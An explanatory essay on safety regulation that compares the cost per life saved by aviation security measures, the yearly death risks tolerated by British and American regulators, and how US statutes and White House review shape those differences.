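They compared these costs with a benchmark of $1 million to $10 million per life. The doors meet the benchmark if they reduce the risk by at least 1.33%, while the marshals fail to meet it even if no other security measure works. At 18.9 QALYs per life, the marshals' cost of $180 million per life is about $9.5 million per QALY, several hundred times the estimated cost of producing a QALY in the NHS.

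The calculation leaves out the danger that reinforced doors can protect an attacker who is already in the cockpit. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Such disasters reduce the benefit of the doors, but they would have to be far more frequent to cancel out 50 lives saved a year.

### Whether a terrorism death should count for more

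There is only weak evidence for using a much higher VSL for terrorism on the grounds that people may dread it more than other causes of death. In a national survey published in 2009, Viscusi found that Americans valued preventing a terrorism death almost twice as highly as preventing a natural-disaster death, but about as highly as preventing a road death. The ordinary VSL is commonly based on road deaths, so this result gives little reason to raise it for terrorism.

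Doubling the VSL wouldn't justify the cost of the marshals. In later work, Stewart and Mueller used $6.5 million per life, and the marshals' $180 million per life is nearly 28 times that. A premium on the VSL also can't explain why the marshals cost 225 times as much per life as the doors, because both would prevent the same deaths.

### How many attacks the marshals would have to stop

A cost per life leaves out destroyed buildings and lost business. It also depends on how often terrorists would attack, which nobody knows. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, therefore turned the question around and asked how often terrorists would have to attack for the spending to be worthwhile. This is called a break-even analysis. Spending breaks even when

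attacks per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × reduction in risk)

The loss from one hijacked plane was estimated at $50 billion, roughly midway between $10 billion for an attack like the one on the Pentagon and $100 billion for one like those on the World Trade Center. The yearly cost of the air marshals had risen to $1.2 billion. To justify that cost, the marshals would have to prevent one such $50 billion attack about every 42 years, which doesn't seem impossible.

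But the marshals would stop very few attacks that other measures wouldn't. Stewart and Mueller estimated that the other measures would foil about 93% of hijackings, even with cautious assumptions, and that adding marshals would raise this to about 94%. Because the marshals would stop only another 1% of attempts, they would break even only if there were 2.4 attempts a year that would succeed without any security. The unrounded estimate is 0.6%, which would require four such attempts a year.

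Stewart and Mueller call these attacks "otherwise successful", which could wrongly suggest that they would get past all the other measures. On the same assumptions, the marshals would stop a tenth of the attacks that did get past all the others, so they would need only about one such attack every four years to justify their cost. Even that rate seems far too high, since no hijackers crashed an American airliner into a target between the 2001 attacks and the paper's publication in 2013.

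Other measures break even with far fewer attempts. Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit while its door is open, would cost $13.5 million a year and reduce the risk by 5%, so they would break even at one attempt every 200 years. Training and arming volunteer pilots costs $22 million a year and reduces the risk by 2%, so it would break even at one attempt every 50 years.

### Deterrence, wider losses and very large attacks

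Defenders of the marshals argue that their main benefit is deterrence, which doesn't show up in arrests or foiled hijackings. The Daily Signal quotes the service's director, Roderick Allison, as saying that the force can deploy very quickly and does what nobody else can. It is also unfair to treat the few attempts since 2001 as evidence that the threat is small, because security may be the reason there have been so few.

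The table shows how many attempts there would have to be each year for the marshals to break even if they were more effective or the losses were larger. Stewart and Mueller calculated the 1% and 2% columns for losses up to $200 billion, and the other figures come from the same formula.

| Loss per attack | Marshals reduce risk by 1% | By 2% | By 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 12 | 6 | 1.2 |
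| $50 billion | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| $100 billion | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| $200 billion | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| $1 trillion | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.012 |

Stewart and Mueller assumed in 2008 that there would be one attempt every ten years. At that rate, the marshals are worthwhile only where the table shows less than 0.1. Even doubling their effectiveness to allow for deterrence wouldn't make them worthwhile at any loss up to $200 billion. They would have to prevent 24% of attacks if an attack caused a loss of $50 billion, or 6% if it caused a loss of $200 billion. That is a lot to expect from marshals on a small fraction of flights, and the benefit would be smaller if terrorists attacked trains instead. The Mershon Center, Mueller's research centre at Ohio State University, reports that the pair's later book reduced the marshals' estimated effect to 0.2%.

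Counting indirect losses lowers the marshals' cost per life saved, but not enough to justify them. The four hijackings in 2001 cost up to $200 billion, of which the deaths accounted for about $20 billion. If a repeat every ten years also caused the other $180 billion in losses each time, the marshals in the 2008 calculation would prevent about $300 million of those losses a year. Subtracting this from the $900 million cost reduces the cost per life from $180 million to $120 million. The doors would prevent about $3 billion in losses for $40 million, so they would save money even without counting the lives saved. A terrorism premium would matter little here, because doubling the value of the lives lost would raise the $200 billion total by only a tenth.

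Very large attacks are the most serious difficulty. A few disasters can account for most of the expected loss from terrorism, and the worst may not have happened yet. If a hijacking could cost $1 trillion, the marshals would break even at about one attempt every eight years with a 1% effect, or one every 17 years with a 2% effect. One way to reach $1 trillion is to include the cost of the wars that followed the 2001 attacks, although the government chose to fight them. Attacks with nuclear or biological weapons could be far worse than a hijacking, but air marshals would do almost nothing to prevent them.

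Governments might also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. Stewart and Mueller argue that governments can absorb losses that would ruin a person or company, so they usually judge risks by their expected loss. This is less convincing for a disaster that would damage the government itself. But fear of a catastrophe doesn't justify an expensive preventive measure when a cheaper one works as well.

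Stewart and Mueller therefore compared the existing marshal service with a cheaper combination of measures, which would cut the marshals' funding by 75%, double the budget for armed pilots and fit secondary barriers to every plane. This combination would cost $357.5 million a year and reduce the risk by 5.8%. Keeping the marshals at full strength as well would cost another $900 million a year and raise the reduction to 5.9%. Even if the country should spend "every available dollar" on protecting air passengers, as an opinion piece in Police Magazine argues, the $900 million should go to whichever security measure protects them most.

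## The yearly risks of death that different safety regimes accept

Regulators have also put numbers on how much danger they leave in place, which can't be inferred from what a government pays to save a life. These numbers are in units that are hard to compare, such as the chance of cancer over a lifetime, of injury per rocket launch, or of equipment failure per hour of flight. Comparing them without converting the units can easily lead to an error of a factor of a hundred.

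American and British workplace safety regulators both use the figure "1 in 1,000", but mean very different things by it. OSHA, the American agency, treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer over a 45-year working life as significant. Britain's HSE treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of death in a single year as the most a worker should face. Someone who worked at the British limit for 45 years would have about a 4.4% chance of dying from the job, more than 40 times the American benchmark.

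### Converting the figures to one unit

For small risks, the conversion is simple:

yearly risk = risk over the whole period / number of years

OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life is therefore about 2 in 100,000 a year. According to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, EPA's general policy on air pollution is that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 may be acceptable for the most exposed person, and that as many people as possible should face no more than 1 in a million. Spread over 70 years, these limits are about 1.4 in a million and 1.4 in 100 million a year. Both are risks of getting cancer, so the risks of dying from it are lower.

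The table gives every figure as the yearly number of chances in a million, as far as possible for the most exposed person.

| Regime | Original figure | Conversion | Yearly chances in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | None | 1,000 |
| OSHA limit for acrylonitrile | 39 in 1,000 over a working life | Divide by 45 | 870 |
| US road deaths (outcome) | About 40,000 a year | Divide by 340 million people | 120 |
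| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | None | 100 |
| US workplace deaths (outcome) | 3 to 4 per 100,000 workers a year | None | 30 to 40 |
| OSHA benchmark | 1 in 1,000 over a working life | Divide by 45 | 22 |
| US rocket launches, public | 1 in a million per launch | Multiply by 10 launches a year | 10 |
| US nuclear goal, cancer | 0.1% of a yearly risk of 2 in 1,000 | Multiply by 0.001 | 2 |
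| EPA cancer range, upper end | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | Divide by 70 | 1.4 |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million a year | None | 1 |
| US nuclear goal, early death | 0.1% of a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000 | Multiply by 0.001 | 0.5 |
| EPA cancer range, lower end | 1 in a million over a lifetime | Divide by 70 | 0.014 |

The road and workplace figures result from millions of decisions by drivers, employers, carmakers and road engineers, not from limits that anyone set. Morrall counted 53,524 road deaths in 1979, or about 240 for every million Americans. The risk has halved since then without any official choosing a tolerable level. Both figures are also averages. In Morrall's data from the early 1980s, miners faced a yearly risk of 550 in a million, five times the average for all jobs.

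OSHA's rules often leave workers facing risks well above its benchmark, the point at which a risk becomes significant enough to regulate. The National Academies list the cancer risks that remain for workers exposed at the legal limits OSHA revised in the 1980s. The remaining risk is 39 times the benchmark for acrylonitrile, 8 times for arsenic, and 5 to 16 times for benzene. OSHA mostly stopped at these limits because it didn't think industry could feasibly go lower.

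### Britain's limits and the duty to go below them

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. HSE normally considers an activity unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if the yearly risk of death is above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear the risk for society's benefit. If the risk is below 1 in a million, HSE usually asks for nothing more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE developed the limits for nuclear power stations after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B plant recommended publishing guidelines, and later applied them more widely.

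HSE admits that the upper limits seldom matter in practice. In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death was 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry, 1 in 14,564 in mining and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Even the risk in farming and forestry was only about one-thirteenth of the limit for workers. HSE based the limits on the activities whose risks are hardest to control, and the risks in most British industries are much lower.

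Britain's duty to keep reducing workers' risks below the limit of 1 in 1,000 is therefore more important than the limit itself. The United States may soon weaken a similar duty. In July 2026, the NRC, the nuclear regulator, proposed to stop requiring that radiation exposure be "as low as reasonably achievable", as Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports. The NRC says the requirement can add costs without a measurable safety benefit, and its dose limits would stay the same. But if some operators now stay well below those limits because of the requirement, their workers' exposure could rise.

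HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It advises councils against most significant housing developments where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It explains that refusing permission for unbuilt houses is relatively cheap, while making an existing site safer can be very expensive. For the same reason, structural engineers set stricter targets where safety costs less.

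### Nuclear plants

Under the American nuclear safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for the average person living within a mile, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying from cancer for people within ten miles. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commissioners adopted these goals in 1986 and have not changed the policy since. They thought 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry.

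According to White's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the NRC assumes that Americans have a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident and 2 in 1,000 of dying from cancer. Its goals are a thousandth of those risks, or 0.5 and 2 in a million. By 2022, accidental deaths had risen to 6.8 in 10,000, largely because of drug overdoses, while cancer deaths had fallen to 1.4 in 1,000. If the NRC updated its figures, it would allow nuclear plants to cause more early deaths because more Americans were overdosing. White doubts that overdoses belong in the comparison, since most people aren't exposed to that risk.

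People often quote another nuclear figure, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. That is a limit on an event inside the plant. In the worst case the NRC used to derive it, a severe accident gives someone living within ten miles about a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The yearly risk to that person is therefore

1/10,000 × 4/1,000 = 0.4 in a million

Confusing the two figures makes the tolerated risk of death look 250 times as high as it is.

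### Rockets and aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, limits the risk of death or serious injury to any member of the public to 1 in a million per launch. The rule does not limit the total risk over a year. About 100 rockets launched from Florida's coast in 2025. A person exposed to the maximum risk at 100 launches in a year would face a total risk of 100 in a million, the same as Britain's yearly limit for the public. Few people, if any, would be in the most dangerous spot for every launch.

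The FAA also limits the risk to the public as a whole. Each launch may cause at most 0.0001 expected casualties, so at most 100 people could be at the individual limit at once. A hundred launches a year would cause at most one expected casualty per century.

Aviation's famous figure of one in a billion per flight-hour isn't in the table because it is not anyone's risk of death. It is the greatest probability that regulators allow for each "catastrophic failure condition" in an airliner's systems, such as a fault that leaves the pilots unable to control the plane. Regulators worked backwards from the safety record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions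 and divided the total equally among them:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

A pilot who flies 1,000 hours a year in an aircraft that only just meets this standard for all 100 conditions would have a yearly risk of death from system failures of 100 in a million. A passenger who flies 20 hours a year would have a risk of 2 in a million. Neither figure includes pilot error, bad weather, collisions or deliberate crashes.

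### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk doesn't protect a community from disaster. Suppose 5,000 people live around a chemical plant, and once every 5,000 years, on average, an explosion kills 50 of them at random. Each resident's yearly risk is 1/5,000 × 50/5,000, or 2 in a million. That is one-fiftieth of Britain's limit for the public, but many people would still object to a plant that could kill 50 residents at once.

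HSE therefore has a separate limit for societal risk. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, so the plant in this example is exactly at the limit. The figure comes from a single case, the industrial sites on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. HSE had studied the sites, and ministers decided that the risk, after some improvements, was just tolerable.

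To extend the limit to other numbers of deaths, an analyst has to decide how quickly the tolerated frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. One way is to hold frequency times harm constant, using the earlier model in which an accident with *N* deaths does harm of *N*^*a*:

tolerated yearly frequency of *N* or more deaths = 1/5,000 × (50/*N*)^*a*

| Deaths | If *a* = 1 | If *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
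| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |

If *a* is 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, and if *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. For 5,000 deaths, the resulting limits differ by a factor of 100, and the Canvey Island case doesn't show which value of *a* is right. HSE also warns that its limit may not suit very different disasters, such as a dam failure or a crush in a stadium.

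In 1980, outside safety advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a rule of this kind, which would have given extra weight to accidents with many early deaths by using a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2. The numerical goals the NRC adopted in 1986 contain no such weighting. They limit the risk to an individual, so they are no stricter for a plant near a city than for one in the countryside.

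### When US agencies acted on cancer risks

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, studied which risks agencies tolerate in practice, rather than which they say they will tolerate in official limits. They compared the estimated risk before each of 132 federal decisions about carcinogens with whether the agency acted. For the most exposed person, they used the agencies' own upper estimates of lifetime cancer risk.

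They found a fairly clear pattern once they considered both that person's risk and the number of cancers expected in the whole population. Agencies always acted above one level of risk and never acted below another, and both levels were lower when a substance threatened the entire country. The yearly figures in the table assume 70 years of exposure.

| Population effect | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
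|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 in 1,000 over a lifetime (57 in a million a year) | 1 in 10,000 (1.4 in a million a year) |
| Whole United States | 3 in 10,000 (4.3 in a million a year) | 1 in a million (0.014 in a million a year) |

The size of the exposed population mattered in EPA's decision on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants. The people most exposed had a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,000, which EPA acknowledged might have justified regulation if it had considered only them. It declined to regulate because it expected so few cancers in total, and because of other factors such as cost.

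Between the two levels, agencies seemed to decide whether to act based on cost, with a cut-off of about $2 million per life saved. Above the upper level, they acted regardless of cost. Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies were.

But the evidence for the $2 million cut-off is limited, since it comes from only 23 chemicals. The risk above which agencies always acted was also about 40 times the risk below which they never acted for small populations, and about 300 times for the whole country. Almost all the decisions behind the combined pattern date from the early 1980s, when agencies' tolerance was changing. Before 1980, they generally ignored only lifetime risks below 1 in a million, whatever the size of the population. A few years later, they were ignoring risks a hundred times as high if few people were exposed.

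One exception at the strict end was the Food and Drug Administration's proposal to ban Orange No. 17, a cosmetic dye, under a law against cancer-causing additives. Morrall puts the risk at 1 in 10 billion and says the ban would have saved one life in 2,000 years.

The levels in the table are also pre-regulation risks. In a follow-up study that the National Academies describe, Travis and a colleague found that 30% of regulated carcinogens still posed an estimated lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000 after agencies had acted.

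### Why similar numbers can mean different things

The road figures count actual deaths, while the nuclear figures are goals for a calculated risk. A plant's calculated risk can be far below the goal. In the risk assessment that White uses for the Surry plant in Virginia, the risk of early death for someone nearby is about 0.016 in a million a year, roughly a thirtieth of the goal. But a calculation covers only the dangers that analysts include. The NRC's 1983 version of the goals left out sabotage because nobody had a basis for measuring it, whereas the road figures include deaths from causes that no engineer foresaw.

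Cancer estimates are usually closer to a worst case than to an average. Travis and colleagues list saccharin, an artificial sweetener, at 1,200 cancer deaths a year, but the Food and Drug Administration said the true number was between zero and 1,200. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that worst-case assumptions may overstate the expected risk by several orders of magnitude. If so, people exposed at EPA's limits face a much lower risk than the table shows.

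The "most exposed person" may not exist either. Primatech (2012), a consultancy, explains that Dutch limits for the public apply to the risk at a location, calculated as if someone were always there. A resident who spent half the week elsewhere would have about half that risk.

Finally, many limits apply to one source at a time. The nuclear goals are for a single plant, and EPA generally assesses one type of polluter at a time. Someone exposed to 50 sources, each at the upper end of EPA's range, would have a yearly cancer risk of about 70 in a million, which is 50 times the figure in the table and more than half the average American's risk of dying on the road.

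### How much of the spread remains

The limits and goals in the main table range from 1,000 in a million to 0.014 in a million, a factor of about 70,000. Much of this spread arises because the table covers workers as well as the public, and because the lower end of EPA's range is a goal for the whole population rather than a limit for the most exposed person. Excluding those, and rockets, whose yearly risk depends on the number of launches, the range for the public is 100 to 0.5 in a million, a factor of 200.

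Some of the remaining difference arises because some figures are ceilings and others are goals. The goals are similar, since Britain's "broadly acceptable" level and the two American nuclear goals are all between 0.5 and 2 in a million. The ceilings are much further apart, with Britain's limit for the public 70 times the upper end of EPA's cancer range. If EPA's worst-case estimates overstate cancer risks tenfold, the real gap is 700-fold.

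The cost of reducing a risk differs so much between hazards that even a gap that large needn't mean British regulators care less about each death.

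## Why the law produces different tolerances, and whether central review has aligned them

Regulators accept such different risks partly because some hazards cost more to reduce than others, but much of the remaining difference comes from the law. Depending on the statute, an American agency may have to ban a hazard whatever the cost, protect health without considering cost, reduce a risk as far as an industry can afford, or weigh costs against benefits. Since 1981 the White House has reviewed agencies' major rules, partly to make them more consistent, but its reviewers have to work within those statutes.

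### One hazard under four laws

Suppose a million people are exposed to a chemical that kills 100 of them a year. A regulator can prevent 90 of these deaths for $1 million each, nine more for $10 million each, and another 0.9 for $100 million per life. A complete ban would prevent the last 0.1 for $1 billion per life.

| Legal test | Assumption | Cost per life of the last step | Deaths left each year |
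|---|---|---|---|
| Protect health | A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 is safe | $1 million | 10 |
| Weigh costs against benefits | The VSL is $14 million | $10 million | 1 |
| Go as far as is feasible | The industry can afford $300 million a year | $100 million | 0.1 |
| Ban | None | $1 billion | 0 |

The science and the prices are the same in every row, but the last step costs a thousand times as much per life under a ban as under the health test. The health test is the least strict here only because the regulator considers a risk of 1 in 100,000 safe. Under the same test, a regulator who thought no risk was safe would have to impose a ban.

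### Bans whatever the cost

In 1958 Congress added the Delaney clause to the food and drug law. The clause bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, and Congress extended the ban to colourings in 1960. The FDA later tried to approve Orange No. 17, the dye whose ban Morrall expected to save one life in 2,000 years, because the agency estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risk was trivial but held that the clause makes no exception for trivial risks.

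A law like this sets no limit on the cost per life saved. Congress has made exceptions when a ban would have been unpopular or impractical. It stopped the FDA from banning saccharin in 1977, and in 1996 it replaced the clause with a more flexible test for pesticide residues. But the clause still applies to colourings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew approval for Red No. 3 in food because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said the dye doesn't act the same way in humans.

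### Health without regard to cost

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must set national limits on common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that EPA may not consider cost in setting them. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed, but added that the Act doesn't require EPA to eliminate every risk, so the agency can still decide which risks are small enough to accept.

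Limits set without considering cost can still have benefits that exceed their costs, and the two at issue in *Whitman* had very different returns. EPA expected its 1997 limit on fine particles to bring $19 billion to $104 billion a year in benefits for $8.6 billion in costs, assuming that some areas would miss the deadline. Under the same assumption, it expected the ozone limit to bring $0.4 billion to $2.1 billion for $1.1 billion. The law professors Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz found in 2014 that EPA's limits had often been less strict than a cost-benefit test would have supported. A regulator that can't consider cost can't justify a stricter limit by showing that its benefits would exceed its costs.

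A stricter reading of the law, however, can raise costs a great deal. In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic, an appeals court held that EPA had to decide what level of a toxic air pollutant was safe before it considered cost. This appears to be the decision behind the roughly thirteenfold rise that Van Houtven and Cropper estimated in the cost of EPA's toxic-substance rules. The ruling may not explain the whole rise, because the later rules covered different substances and the later figure is per cancer case instead of per life.

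### As far as an industry can afford

OSHA must protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". It cut the limit for benzene from 10 parts per million to 1, but the Supreme Court overturned the rule in 1980 because OSHA hadn't shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. As an illustration, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA took its benchmark of 1 in 1,000 over a working life from this passage, not from any calculation of what workers would accept.

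A year later, the Court rejected textile companies' argument that OSHA also had to show that the benefits of its limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease, justified the cost. It held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already decided to put workers' health above everything except feasibility. So OSHA must ignore small risks, but it must reduce a significant risk until it is no longer significant or the industry can do no more.

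This makes the cost per life depend on how rich an industry is. As a rough screening test, OSHA generally assumes that an industry can afford costs below 1% of its revenue. Suppose a tighter limit would prevent five deaths a year in each of two industries, and each would have to spend the full 1% to meet it. The law would require an industry with $10 billion in revenue to spend $20 million per life saved and one with $500 million to spend $1 million, even though the workers' lives are worth the same.

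OSHA's mandate may be at risk. Texas trade associations have sued, arguing that the statute is unconstitutional because it gives OSHA too little guidance (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, 2026).

### The asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", but required the agency to use the "least burdensome" restriction that would work. In 1989 EPA banned most asbestos products. It expected the ban to prevent 148 to 202 deaths at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

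In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban. The judges found that EPA had chosen a ban without working out what milder restrictions would achieve, and hadn't properly considered the dangers of substitutes. They also looked at products separately. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved, and banning shingles $72 million to $106 million. The judges remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over 13 years as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

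The judges were right that a reasonable average cost per life saved can hide individual bans that cost far too much. But they also overturned the ban on asbestos in brakes, which accounted for most of the lives EPA expected to save. EPA didn't try to ban another existing chemical under this part of the Act for about 25 years. A balancing test can therefore prevent cheap ways of saving lives as well as expensive ones if the agency has to analyse every alternative before it can act.

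Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. EPA now decides whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and if it is, must restrict the chemical enough to remove the unreasonable risk. EPA still considers cost when it chooses between restrictions, but it no longer has to prove that it picked the least burdensome one. In 2024 it used the new law to ban the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. The revised test probably allows a higher cost per life saved than the old one, and it should make cheap rules easier to issue.

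### Scares, lobbies and narrow agencies

Congress often writes safety laws in response to particular deaths. Reese's Law, which covers products with small batteries that children can swallow, is named after a toddler who died after swallowing one. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission's Federal Register notice, Congress exempted the agency from the usual cost-benefit requirement for this law and for some rules on toys and baby products. So even a single agency can stop tightening its rules at different levels of risk for different products.

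Railways provide a more expensive example. In 2008, weeks after a train collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress required many railways to install positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain accidents. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Federal Railroad Administration valued the deaths prevented over 20 years at $175 million to $269 million, and the injuries at $133 million to $204 million. Together, at the department's VSL of $6 million, these equal 51 to 79 lives. The agency estimated the cost at about $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion. After subtracting other benefits, the system cost roughly $165 million to $185 million per equivalent life saved.

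Lobbying can raise costs too. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, 1981) describes how producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States joined environmentalists in supporting a requirement that new power plants install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Many plants could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning low-sulphur western coal, but eastern miners would have lost their jobs.

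Lawsuits can change the priorities of both agencies and Congress. Viscusi notes that asbestos regulation was lax for years, although the risks were large and the precautions fairly cheap. After a wave of lawsuits, EPA and OSHA imposed strict limits that some observers thought went too far. Publicity can also make small dangers seem large. The traces of benzene found in Perrier bottled water never posed a large risk, but the brand didn't recover its market share even after the company removed the benzene.

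Breyer argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), published while he was an appeals judge, that these causes reinforce one another. In his account, people overestimate unfamiliar dangers, so Congress writes strict and detailed laws. Agencies then have to regulate with poor data, and their cautious assumptions produce alarming estimates that frighten people further.

Breyer also thought that agencies suffer from tunnel vision. An agency that works on one hazard wants to eliminate it, even when the last 10% of the risk costs far more to remove than the rest. One of his own cases concerned a waste site in New Hampshire, where the parties were fighting over whether to spend another $9.3 million on soil that was already mostly clean. The extra money would have allowed children to eat small amounts of the soil safely on 245 days a year instead of 70, but the site was a swamp where no children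 played.

Breyer wanted a small group of senior civil servants, with experience in several agencies and some protection from politics, to set priorities across the government. The risk analyst Adam Finkel replied in 1995 that Breyer had misread the science. He argued that official risk estimates aren't reliably too high, partly because some people are much more vulnerable to carcinogens than others. Breyer also relied on the kind of cost-per-life figures that Heinzerling later showed to be unreliable at the extremes. It isn't obvious that experts should overrule voters about which risks matter, especially when the disagreement is about fairness.

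Breyer's account explains why an agency might write expensive rules to remove the last traces of a chemical. It explains less well why rules are missing, as when officials neglected asbestos for decades even though the danger was large and cheap to reduce. Old laws also last because Congress rarely revisits them. Dobkin and colleagues count 68 new federal laws in 2025, compared with 2,441 regulations.

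### How White House review works

In February 1981 President Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, which told agencies not to issue a regulation unless its benefits outweighed its costs, and to send analyses of major rules to the White House first. But the order applied only as far as the law allowed, and the Supreme Court's decision in the cotton dust case four months later meant that it largely did not apply to OSHA's most important health rules.

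In 1993 President Clinton replaced President Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. It requires a rule's benefits to "justify" its costs, whereas Reagan's order required them to outweigh the costs. The change leaves more room for benefits that nobody can price. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2010 that about 600 rules a year were significant enough for review. About 100 of these needed a full cost-benefit analysis, mostly because they would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Until 2025 the order didn't require independent agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to submit their rules for review.

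OIRA's staff can clear a draft rule, negotiate changes, or return it with a letter explaining what is wrong. An agency that disagrees can appeal to the president. Much of OIRA's influence comes from negotiation, because agencies would rather change or withdraw a rule than have it returned. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 85 rules that were changed, withdrawn or returned in the year to June 2002, and found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them.

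Graham used the office more aggressively. In his first year OIRA returned about twenty rules, more than in all eight years of the Clinton administration. He also introduced the "prompt letter", which suggests that an agency regulate something. One of the first, in September 2001, urged the FDA to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats, which cause heart disease. The FDA issued the rule in 2003 and expected it to prevent 250 to 500 deaths a year for a one-time cost of $140 million to $250 million. Even if the effect lasted only ten years, the cost would be at most $100,000 per death prevented. The FDA had already proposed the rule in 1999, so OIRA can take credit only for speeding it up.

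A return from OIRA can stop a rule that costs too much, and a prompt can start one that saves lives cheaply. Reallocation requires both, but although agencies have to send OIRA their drafts, nobody has to tell it about good rules that agencies never wrote.

### The fight over Circular A-4

In 2003 the White House budget office issued Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis. The office noted that most studies put the VSL between $1 million and $10 million, but it didn't choose a figure. It told agencies to explain their choices and be consistent where they could. A rule that costs $5 million per life saved would pass or fail depending on which end of that range an agency picked. In practice, agencies' values differed much less than the circular allowed. Congress removed one source of variation in a 2004 spending law, which barred agencies from spending money on analyses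 that adjusted the VSL for age.

The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final version set a default discount rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft, and still recommended that agencies consider weighting benefits and costs by income. Under the suggested weights, a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for someone with half the median income as for someone with the median income.

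The lower discount rate would have helped rules against slow-developing diseases. If a rule costs $5 million today for each death it prevents 30 years from now, its cost per discounted life is about $9 million at 2% and about $38 million at 7%. At a VSL of $14 million, its benefits exceed its costs only at the lower rate.

Joseph Cordes, one of the economists who reviewed the draft for the government, thought the old 7% discount rate was too high but 1.7% was too precise and perhaps too low. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) suggests a default of about 3%, with alternatives from 2% to 5%. He also worried that agencies would discount and account for income in different ways, making their analyses harder to compare. He preferred to show separately who gains and who pays, and leave the weighting to politicians.

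The revision had little time to affect regulation. It applied to most new proposals from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version.

### The 2025 orders

The same order, published in the Federal Register (2025), requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose or issue a new one. It also required the total cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year, after counting savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero". In later years, each agency gets a limit, which can be negative, on the costs it may add.

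The order limits only costs and doesn't count lives saved, although a cost limit could in theory push an agency to repeal its least cost-effective rules first. A rule that cost as much as the one requiring automatic brakes, but prevented one death a year instead of hundreds, would use up just as much of the Transportation Department's allowance.

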